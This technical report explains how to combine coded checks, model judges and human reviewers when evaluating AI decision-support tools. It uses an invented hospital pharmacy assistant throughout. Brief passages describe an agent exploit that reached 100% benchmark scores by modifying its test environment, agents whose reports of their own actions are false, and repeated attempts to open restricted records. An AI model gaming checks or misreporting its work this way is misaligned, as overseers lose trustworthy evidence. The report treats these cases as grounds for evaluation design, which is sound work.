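# Combining automated checks with human review when evaluating AI decision-support systems

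## What decision-support systems do and what can check them

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation to help them make a decision. It may rank treatment options, summarize a long case file, estimate a risk or find the guideline passages that bear on a question. Hospitals used drug-interaction alerts and banks used credit scores long before language models. An alert either fires or does not, whereas a language model writes several sentences of advice, with reasons and references, and any of those sentences can be wrong.

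*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is unusually exact about what "support" means. It lists four conditions that software must meet to fall outside US medical device regulation. Under one, the software may inform or influence a clinician's decision but may not replace or direct the clinician's judgment. Another requires that the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software. FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Software can meet these legal conditions and still give bad advice, but the conditions do show that users need to see the basis for the advice and have time to review it if they are to make a real decision.

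Evaluating a decision-support system differs from overseeing its individual recommendations. A user, such as a pharmacist or loan officer, oversees a recommendation by reviewing it and then accepting, changing or rejecting it. Evaluators grade many outputs against written criteria, usually both before and after a release, to learn how often and in what ways the system goes wrong.

Oversight can become a formality without anyone intending it. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, recounts the case of SCHUFA, a German company that supplied banks with credit scores. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, but employees routinely relied on the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that their part was not meaningful and treated the score as an automated decision. For an evaluator, this means that a user's acceptance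 is weak evidence that an output was good, since people tend to accept what a system proposes (automation bias). Users still need to look at the case in hand, even when the system has done well in evaluation.

Microsoft recommends in undated design guidance that teams start by evaluating outputs that people use to decide or act, because readers may rely on them without checking the source. By that standard, nearly everything a decision-support system produces is a high priority for evaluation.

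### An invented example

This report uses the following invented example throughout. A hospital's pharmacists have an assistant built on a language model. A doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. A pharmacist must approve, change or query the order before the ward gives the drug. The pharmacist asks the assistant about the dose.

The assistant reads the patient's allergies, laboratory results and current medicines, and searches a library of clinical guidelines. It then returns a structured recommendation, with fixed fields for the drug, dose, unit, route, interval, reasons and citations to guideline passages. The assistant may read only what the pharmacist's role permits, such as the medication list but not psychotherapy notes. It must follow the hospital's formulary, which lists approved medicines and the conditions on their use. It may decline to recommend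 anything, for instance when the record has no recent kidney result. The pharmacist makes the decision in every case.

Both the user and the task are ordinary. FDA includes pharmacists among the professionals its guidance covers and lists drug formulary guidelines as an example of decision support.

### Coded checks, model judges and reviewers

Three kinds of evaluator can grade the assistant's answers: program code, another language model, and people. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses this division, and the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses nearly the same one.

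A coded check is a test written in ordinary program logic. For the assistant, code can parse the record, confirm that the dose field holds a number and look up the drug in the formulary table. Each run takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing; the expense is in writing and maintaining the check. The check always returns the same result for the same output, log or database state. However, it is rigid, so a check written to accept "twice daily" will reject "every 12 hours" unless a programmer has allowed for that wording.

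A system's outputs can vary even when the check applied to them is repeatable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, warns that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes random choice between words. One cause is the way a provider batches requests. The assistant may therefore pass a coded check one day and fail it the next, though the check has not changed. Consistent success becomes less likely over repeated runs. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Saving each output and grading the saved copy separates variation in the system from variation in the evaluator.

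A model judge is a language model instructed to grade another system's output, usually against a rubric of written criteria and a scale. It can read free text, so it can assess things a coded check can't, and it costs far less than a person. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with clinicians at grading summaries of patient records. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, while clinicians took about 600 seconds. At those rates, grading a thousand summaries one at a time would take the judge about six hours and cost $50, while clinicians would need about 167 hours. However, the study compared clinicians with the median of seven runs of the judge, which raises the cost to about 35 cents per summary. The judge was also a model from early 2025, and newer ones will have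 different prices and speeds.

A model judge may change its verdict when it grades the same answer again. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 health consultations, with 1,022 grading criteria, to Japanese practice and used an automated grader to score answers from 18 language models. They estimated the noise from re-grading at 7.3% of verdicts. When a team compares two versions of its assistant, a difference of a few points could be due to this noise alone.

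A reviewer is a person who grades outputs for the evaluation, not the user who relies on them at work. Reviewers with the right training can notice problems the rubric doesn't cover, but they are slow, expensive and hard to keep. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. The team's experts reported fatigue from repetitive tasks and had trouble designing evaluation criteria when developers asked them to. The team ended up combining expert review, the developers' judgment and scores from a model judge. The study covers one small team, but fatigue is not specific to teaching.

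Human judgments also vary. In the Japanese study, two physicians independently judged whether answers met the criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of the items. We can't tell from these figures whether people or automated graders are more consistent, because the 75.6% compares two people, while the 7.3% compares an automated grader with itself.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance, says automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but recommends them as useful where time, expertise or resources are short. A shortage of expertise, however, also makes the automated scores harder to check. IMDA and the International Network both want human graders to confirm these scores on a sample, and a hospital without pharmacists to spare for grading would struggle to do this.

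### Sorting the requirements

The choice of evaluator for a requirement depends mostly on whether someone can state the right result in advance, as a condition that a program can test using the output, the log or the database. If so, the requirement should get a coded check; otherwise, it needs a model judge or a reviewer.

In the question, "in advance" means that the condition is set before anyone sees the answer; otherwise a person is judging the case, even if only briefly. "A program can decide" rules out vague terms, because code can decide whether a dose exceeds a stated maximum but not whether it is reasonable. The last part concerns evidence, which often lies outside the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking, when what counts is whether the database contains a reservation. Similarly, the pharmacy assistant's denial that it opened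 restricted notes proves nothing, and the access log settles whether it did.

Published guidance also favors code for checks that a program can perform. IMDA finds rule-based evaluators most suitable for criteria that are "objective and verifiable". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reserves model judges for answers that a program cannot verify. Anthropic prefers code where possible, models where necessary or where flexibility helps, and people for additional validation.

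Some yes-or-no checks are not suited to code. Microsoft recommends clear pass-or-fail checks, including one that fails any output that invents an owner, a date or a commitment. Applying that check means reading the source material and comparing its meaning with the output's.

Most requirements fail the sorting test as first written, but some of their parts pass when considered separately. Suppose the formulary allows a restricted antibiotic to be recommended only if the infection team has approved it or no unrestricted antibiotic is suitable. Code can look up whether the drug is restricted and whether the database holds an approval, but it cannot judge what is "suitable" without further rules. The hospital can supply some by treating an unrestricted drug as unsuitable whenever the record shows an allergy to it or a laboratory result shows resistance. Code can check both conditions, but a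 pharmacist, or a model judge in the pharmacist's place, would still have to read the case for reasons that nobody listed, such as a patient who cannot swallow tablets or an interaction with a medicine mentioned only in a nurse's free-text note.

The same division runs through all seven requirements on the assistant.

| Requirement | Coded part | Remainder that needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The record parses, and every required field holds an allowed type, unit and range | Whether the free-text reasons agree with the fields |
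| Citations | Each cited passage exists in the current guideline library, and any quotation matches it | Whether the passage backs the claim for this patient |
| Authorization | The access log shows no read outside the pharmacist's role | Whether the question called for every permitted read |
| Policy rules | The drug is on the formulary, and a restricted drug has an approval on file | Whether an exception applies, such as "no suitable alternative" |
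| Omissions | Facts that the author of a test case listed in advance appear in the answer | Whether an unlisted fact would have changed the decision |
| Usefulness | The answer arrives in time and concerns the drug on the order | Whether the answer helps the pharmacist decide |
| Refusals | The assistant declines when required data are missing, and answers the test cases that experts marked as answerable | Whether a refusal was right in a case that nobody marked |

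The share of checking that code can do varies greatly between rows, from almost all of it for format to almost none for usefulness. The coded checks for omissions and refusals rely on human judgment more than the table suggests, because they need test cases that an expert has already worked through. The expert judges each case once, when writing it, and the program applies that judgment every time the test runs. This works well for a test set but not in live use, where no one has marked the cases.

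The sorting test also does not determine whether a model judge or a human reviewer should grade the remainder. That depends on the number of outputs, the harm a wrong grade could do, and whether the judge's grades have matched people's on the criterion in question. This agreement needs checking separately for each criterion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a study by Williams and colleagues found that the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

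Breaking requirements into parts also has a drawback. The International Network warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever machines can score, so that a convenient proxy replaces what the evaluation was meant to measure. If the hospital reports 99% compliance with its formulary based on coded checks alone, the figure covers only allergies, resistance and approvals, but readers will probably assume it also covers suitability.

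### False passes and false fails

Every check, whether it is code, a judge or a reviewer, makes two kinds of mistake. It can accept a bad output, which is a false pass, or reject a good one, which is a false fail.

The two errors need separate rates, each with its own denominator. Suppose 10 of 100 answers from the assistant are bad, and a check accepts 3 of the bad ones and rejects 9 of the good ones. Its false pass rate is 3 in 10, or 30%, and its false fail rate is 9 in 90, or 10%. It classifies 88 answers correctly. A check that accepted everything would classify 90 correctly but catch no bad answers. The hospital therefore learns very little from overall accuracy when bad answers are rare.

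Software testing offers a good example of a false pass. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a research organization that measures AI capabilities, covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A benchmark that ran only the functional tests would have passed that code. The pass would be false only if the requirement went beyond working code. Those agents are long out of date, and the problem may be much more or less common now, but functional tests still don't measure these qualities.

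False fails can distort results just as badly. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found, among other faults, that the grading penalized "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after the grading and some ambiguous tasks were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive setup. Rigid grading therefore explains only part of the rise. A similar check for the pharmacy assistant would reject "0.5 g" because the answer key has "500 mg".

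A judge or reviewer can also produce a false fail by applying a bad rubric correctly. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Hisada and colleagues compared a plain translation of it with their version for Japan. In one case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have penalized an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Across the criteria whose text they modified, switching versions changed 17.7% of verdicts, compared with 7.3% from re-grading. A hospital that borrows a rubric from another country's health system should expect a similar effect.

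Whether a false pass or a false fail does more harm depends on when the check runs. Before a release, a false pass lets a fault reach the wards, while a false fail wastes an afternoon of the developers' time. If the check screens live answers, a false fail withholds good advice from a pharmacist who is waiting for it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Calculating either error rate requires knowing which outputs are bad. For the judgment column of the table, that knowledge comes from reviewers, so it matters how much they agree. The simple measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when one verdict is common. Two reviewers who each accepted 87% of answers at random would agree about 77% of the time.

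Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which the reviewers' agreement did exceed it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

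Take 100 answers from the invented assistant. Two reviewers both accept 80 and both reject 6, and the other 14 split evenly between them.

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (80 + 6) / 100 = 0.86. Each reviewer accepts 87% of answers and rejects 13%, so by chance they would both accept 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.757 of the answers and both reject 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017. Chance agreement (p_e) is therefore about 0.774, and kappa is (0.860 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38.

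The gap between 0.86 and 0.38 comes from the rejections. Each reviewer rejected 13 answers, but only 6 were the same, so each reviewer's list leaves out 7 of the 13 answers the other rejected. A hospital that wants to find bad answers should worry about this disagreement, which raw agreement doesn't show.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the same reviewers had both accepted 43 answers, both rejected 43 and disagreed on 14, with each accepting seven that the other rejected, raw agreement would again be 0.86, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.72. Kappa values are therefore hard to compare between sample sets with different shares of bad answers, and it is sensible to publish the four counts along with the coefficient.

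Real figures show the same effect. The two physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues had a kappa of 0.51 on 911 shared items. They agreed on 75.6% of the items, a lower rate than the invented reviewers, but their kappa was higher because their verdicts were more evenly balanced. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.50. Kappa can also measure agreement between a model judge and people. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of patients' questions about surgery, a judge agreed with the physicians' reference verdicts on 93.1% of items, with a kappa of 0.852. The two studies don't establish whether judges agree with physicians better than physicians agree with each other, because they used different tasks and grading schemes. The surgical study sorted answers into four categories within a clearly defined framework.

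Kappa does not measure correctness either, since two pharmacists who misread a guideline in the same way will agree perfectly. A low value may result from a careless reviewer or a vague criterion, and readers cannot tell which from the value alone. Anthropic treats disagreement mainly as a fault in the task, which it says needs refinement if two experts working independently would not reach the same verdict. Microsoft advises putting off any check that two reviewers would score differently. This advice is sound for citations or formulary rules but works less well for usefulness. Competent pharmacists may disagree about usefulness because they want different things from an answer, and putting off the check would leave the hospital not knowing whether the assistant helps anyone.

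## Checking output format and citations

Code can check almost everything about output format. Citation checking also starts with code, but it soon requires a judge or reviewer to read the source.

### What a validator decides

The pharmacy assistant returns its recommendation as a record in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. A schema is a machine-readable description of the form the record must take. It lists the required fields and gives each a type, such as text or number, and sometimes a range or set of allowed values. A program called a validator parses the record, compares each field with the schema, and accepts or rejects the whole record.

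Suppose the patient weighs 64 kg and the doctor has ordered an invented drug, antibiotic A. The assistant returns this record:

```json
{
  "drug": "antibiotic A",
  "dose": 500,
  "unit": "mg/kg",
  "route": "oral",
  "interval_hours": 24,
  "reasons": "Kidney function is reduced, so ...",
  "citations": ["G12-3", "G12-8", "G30-2", "G30-5", "G41-1"]
}
```

The validator applies one rule to each field, and every field is required.

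| Field | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| drug | Text, from the list of formulary names | Pass |
| dose | Number above 0 and no higher than 2,000 | Pass |
| unit | "mg", "g" or "mg/kg" | Pass |
| route | "oral" or "intravenous" | Pass |
| interval_hours | Whole number from 4 to 72 | Pass |
| reasons | Text, not empty | Pass |
| citations | List with at least one identifier | Pass |

The record is valid, but the unit should be "mg", not "mg/kg". Taken literally, the answer recommends 500 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 32,000 mg per dose instead of 500 mg. The validator accepts it because each rule checks a single field, and both 500 and "mg/kg" are acceptable on their own.

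Code can catch an error such as "500 mg/kg" by checking the dose's number and unit together. If the formulary gives no dose of antibiotic A above 15 mg/kg, the code can reject any larger number paired with "mg/kg". A check against the patient record catches more errors. The code uses the patient's weight to convert the dose to milligrams, then compares it with the formulary's limit for the patient's kidney function. Suppose the limit is 500 mg when creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 ml a minute. For a 64 kg patient with a clearance of 24 ml a minute, the code rejects 500 mg/kg, which comes to 32,000 mg. It also rejects 12 mg/kg, which passes the first check but comes to 768 mg.

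Both checks also need lower limits, since a unit error can make a dose too small to work. The check against the record should include the date of the latest kidney result. If that result is a month old and the patient has since become worse, the code will apply too high a limit and produce a false pass.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing a record that breaks the schema, whereas a validator rejects the record after it is written. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. A constrained decoder tracks how much of the record is complete and which tokens the schema allows at that point. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and picks from the allowed ones. For example, if the schema allows only the units "mg", "g" and "mg/kg", the decoder can pick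 only a token that begins one of these after the field name "unit".

This controls only the form of the output, so the wrong unit in the example would get through. It can also force an error. If the right dose is in international units but the schema allows only three other units, the model has to choose one of those. The schema for a decision-support system therefore needs a valid way for the model to decline, such as a status field that allows "no recommendation".

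*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) measured how often valid records contain wrong values. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in their answers with a human-verified value. On 5,000 text records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema more than 99.9% of the time, but only about 82.5% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. The best model for values, GLM-4.7, reached 83.0%. The best score on meeting transcripts was 23.7%. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that no validator would detect.

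These figures overstate the errors somewhat. The scoring required an exact match, so it marked "United States" wrong where the answer key had "American", and marked correct items wrong if they were in a different order. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score on the text records rose to 88.7%. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and newer models may do better.

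They tested constrained decoding on three models, using the meeting transcripts. The share of valid records rose by almost ten points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The fall is surprising because constrained decoding is supposed to guarantee validity. Records that hit the study's limit on output length would fail even under perfect enforcement, which may explain part of it. A team should therefore keep its validator even when the provider enforces the schema. The accuracy of the values changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests extraction from everyday emails, also treats perfect structure and correct values as separate goals that can conflict.

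Format checks need so little compute that they can run on every answer and after every change to the prompt. In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a small model's pass rate on structured extraction dropped from 100% to 90% after a switch to a generic prompt.

### The citation ladder

The schema requires at least one citation, but an identifier in the right field could point to anything. It helps to check citations in steps, each of which asks for more than the one before:

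1. The answer contains a citation.
2. The citation leads to a real document.
3. Any words that the answer quotes occur in that document.
4. The passage supports the claim.
5. The source is current and applies to this patient.
6. Every claim that needs a source has one.

Code alone can check the first three. The fourth needs a model judge or a reviewer. For the fifth, code can compare dates and editions, but deciding whether a source applies to a patient often takes judgment. The sixth starts from the claims instead of the citations, so a model judge or reviewer has to decide which claims need a source before code can count the ones that lack it.

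A team can get citations in more answers by asking for them. *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education* reports that 19 of 20 answers contained citations when the prompt required peer-reviewed sources, compared with 5 of 20 when it did not. The experiment didn't check whether the references were genuine, so some of the added citations may be invented.

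### Real documents and real quotations

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether cited web addresses worked. Their program requested each page and, if it failed to open, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Finding no copy suggested that the model had invented the address, since an archived copy would show that the page had once existed. Across ten models and research agents, 5–18% of the addresses failed to open and 3–13% had probably never existed. In a second test on experts' questions, all three models did poorly on healthcare questions, and 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's healthcare links failed.

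This problem is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues let the three models run the link checker on their own answers and make corrections, confirmed failures fell below 1% for each model. But many publishers block automated requests, and between 10% and 20% of the links in the final answers remained unclassified. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. Failing every link that a program can't open would therefore produce many false fails. A page that the archive never captured would also count as invented.

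The hospital has an easier task because its guideline library is closed, so code only has to look up an identifier. But a real document may still be the wrong one to cite. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found tools citing syndicated and copied versions of articles instead of the originals. A hospital library may hold both a guideline and a ward handbook's summary of it, and the system could cite the summary instead of the guideline.

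Code can check a quotation by searching for it in the source. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether cancer trials had admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both. The models read 200 abstracts, three times each, and had to support each answer with an exact quotation. A program evened out the spacing and then searched for the quotation as one unbroken string. It found a valid quotation in 83.3% of runs for GPT-5.2 and 91.2% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. In most of the other runs, the model gave no quotation, often because it judged the abstract unclear. At least 96% of the quotations the models gave were exact.

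Requiring quotations made all three models decline to answer slightly more often. It also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.5% to 72.5%, while the other two models' accuracy did not change significantly.

Exact matching can reject an accurate quotation because a dash or final period differs. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* describes a looser test that removes everything except letters and digits before comparing. That would be dangerous for doses, because it would treat "2.5 mg" as identical to "25 mg" and "<30" as identical to ">30". A pharmacy check can treat different kinds of dash as equal, but it has to keep decimal points and comparison signs.

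### Whether the passage supports the claim

Scores drop sharply at this step. Windisch and colleagues had all three models judge whether each quotation supported its answer. The judges accepted between 48.0% and 78.8% of quotations, depending on the pairing of model and judge. For example, GPT-5.2 accepted 48.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's quotations, while Gemini accepted 59.0% of its own. This gap doesn't necessarily show favoritism, because Gemini was also at least as lenient as the other judges with the other two models' quotations. Gemini's answers were the most accurate of the three, even though its quotations had the least support.

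*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured three of these properties separately for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports. A parser written in ordinary code paired each sentence with its citation, and another program fetched the page. A model judge then checked whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers reviewed 50–100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it.

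| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will usually find the right subject, which makes unsupported claims easy to miss. However, some of the failures may come from the method. The parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge also scored uncertain cases as unsupported. Even with some allowance for this, cited pages match the topic much more often than they support the claim.

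Onweller and colleagues found that support fell when they increased the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. From 2 to 150 calls, it dropped from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. A hospital that tests its assistant on short, simple questions could therefore overestimate how well it cites sources for complicated patients. The study covered the open web, so support may differ in a small library of guidelines.

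The most careful evidence on legal research tools comes from human grading. For the Stanford-led study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) assembled 202 legal questions, 162 of which they wrote or adapted, and registered them publicly before testing. They tested two commercial tools in March and April 2024 and a third in May. They called a correct answer "grounded" if its key claims cited valid sources, "misgrounded" if a cited source did not support the claim, and "ungrounded" if key claims had no citation. They counted false or misgrounded answers as hallucinations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. A grader who had not seen the first verdicts re-graded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% (kappa 0.77).

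The rates count false answers as well as bad citations, so they don't measure citation support alone, and the products have changed since. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its links did lead to real documents, but that is only the second step of the ladder. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, as support for the opposite of what the court decided.

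The SourceCheckup evaluation tested whether the sources cited in language models' medical answers supported individual statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in this evaluation, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

A judge's verdict on support depends on how much of the claim the passage has to cover. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has the judge rate a passage as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, a passage that recommends antibiotic A without giving a dose could count as support for the claim "give 500 mg of antibiotic A". For the pharmacy assistant, the judge's instructions should require the passage to support any drug, dose, interval and kind of patient that the claim mentions.

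### Outdated sources and missing citations

A passage can support a claim and still be out of date. Code can detect some outdated passages if the library records each guideline's edition and whether a newer one has replaced it. Magesh and colleagues describe an error that this check would miss. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that described *Casey*'s standard. No court had overturned the cited case, and LexisNexis's own status marker for it was positive. Similarly, a current hospital document may repeat a dose from a withdrawn guideline.

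Whether a source applies also depends on the population it covers, its study design and the authority of its publisher. Code can compare a patient's age with a guideline's stated age range, but a pharmacist may have to decide whether advice for stable outpatients suits someone in intensive care.

A claim based on an overruled case is still wrong after the citation is removed. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect the software added citations after writing the text and suppressed those with a warning flag. Without the citations, readers had no way to discover the problem. A filter that deletes bad citations should also delete or flag the claims that relied on them.

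To find uncited claims, an evaluator first has to decide which sentences need a source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses a model for this and discards sentences that don't need one before looking for mistakes. Under the prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, concrete facts, numbers and comparisons need citations, but transitions and restatements of the question do not. A claim that needs a citation but lacks one scores zero.

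Without this step, an answer can score well by citing sources only for trivial details. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cites sources for the title and for the fact that the book is a novel, but none for "three months", the only thing the user asked. An uncited claim may still have a basis. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that answers mixed evidence from cited pages with uncited search results and the model's own memory. A missing citation still means extra work for a pharmacist, who has no source to open and check.

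None of these steps shows whether the assistant missed a better source. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) compared five research tools with human-written literature reviews, and most of the tools found under 6% of the same papers. A tool could fail this test of coverage even if every citation it gave was sound.

### Five citations from one answer

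Suppose the developers correct the unit, and the assistant now recommends 500 mg every 24 hours with the same five citations. "G12-3" means passage 3 of guideline 12, and each citation comes with a short quotation. The reasons contain six claims:

- Antibiotic A is the first choice for this infection (G12-3).
- The kidneys clear most of the drug (G12-8).
- The dose at this level of kidney function is 500 mg (G30-2).
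- The interval is 24 hours (G30-5).
- The drug does not interact with the patient's blood thinner (G41-1).
- The pharmacist should recheck kidney function in two days (no citation).

| Step | Finding | Citations left |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The answer has five citations | 5 |
| Real document | The library has no guideline 41 | 4 |
| Quoted words | All four quotations match, though one has a different kind of dash | 4 |
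| Support | G12-3 calls the drug an alternative, and G30-2 gives 500 mg for milder kidney disease | 2 |
| Current and applicable | A newer edition has replaced guideline 30, which removes G30-5 | 1 |
| Every claim sourced | One of the six claims has a sound citation | 1 |

If the hospital ran only the first three checks, it would report that four of the five citations were valid. The dose may still be right, since 500 mg is within the formulary's limit for this patient, but a pharmacist who opens G30-2 to confirm it will find a dose for someone else. The hospital could also save money by checking editions before asking a judge about support. Code would then reject both passages from guideline 30, so the judge would read two passages instead of four, and the same citation would still pass every check.

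### Whether the model used the passage

The surviving citation backs the claim that the kidneys clear most of the drug. For a real antibiotic, a model could easily have learned this in training, written it from memory and then attached a supporting passage. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A reviewer can't establish the causal effect by comparing the answer with the source, because faithful and post-rationalized citations may look identical.

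Researchers therefore change the passages and check whether the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the passages.

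The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. Three research agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. These results show that matching words can attract a citation, but not which citations in ordinary use are unfaithful. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

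In an earlier experiment with a larger model, Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. They did not include a comparison with unaltered passages, and Khan and Bhuyan's results show why one is needed. In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, the model cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time. But it had cited the same passage every time before the alteration, because they had chosen passages it already cited for other sentences. It is unknown how much of the 57% would remain after a similar comparison.

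The hospital can use a copy of its library to test whether the assistant's answers depend on the passages it cites. An evaluator changes the dose in a guideline passage from 500 mg to a plausible 250 mg, makes the same change everywhere else the library repeats that dose, and asks the assistant the same question again. If the assistant still recommends 500 mg and cites the altered passage, it did not get the dose from that passage. Such an assistant could pass every citation check today and then, after the guideline changes, keep recommending the old dose while citing the new edition.

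## Checking authorization and known policy rules

An answer with a correct dose and sound citations can still break a rule. The assistant may have opened notes that the pharmacist has no right to see, or recommended a dose that the hospital allows only with special approval. Code can test for much of this, as long as it checks the assistant's actions rather than its account of them.

### Testing outcomes

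An authorization test for the pharmacy assistant checks the access log for the records the assistant read, the answer for what it disclosed, and the database for any changes, such as to an order that should still be waiting for a pharmacist's approval.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system in which an AI agent writes code to check other agents' work. They instruct it to rely on the database over the conversation when both are relevant to a requirement, since an agent's account can be false. In one of their banking cases, a simulated customer gives her date of birth and address, and the agent logs that it has verified her identity. The researchers then removed only the logging step, so the database held no record of verification. The conversation still read like a proper identity check, and a coded check written without their added instructions passed the altered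 case.

The assistant must not be able to alter the evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving a single task, because the benchmarks ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify and relied on the output. The hospital's record system should therefore write the access log somewhere the assistant can't access.

The log should also include blocked attempts. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) tests financial agents, but its graders of database state and actions cover only the calls that went through, not those a gate denied. If the assistant tries to open psychotherapy notes forty times and the record system blocks it each time, nothing leaks, but the hospital would want to know about the attempts because the block could later fail.

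### A table of roles and records

The expected results fit in a table with a row for each role and a column for each kind of record. This table is invented, like the rest of the example.

| Role | Medicines and allergies | Laboratory results | Psychotherapy notes | Patients on other wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward pharmacist | Read | Read | No read | No read |
| Mental health pharmacist | Read | Read | Read | No read |
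| Pharmacy technician | Read | No read | No read | No read |

Each cell needs at least one test case. In the cell for a ward pharmacist and psychotherapy notes, the case passes if the log has no record of the notes being read, the answer contains no information found only in the notes, and the order is still pending.

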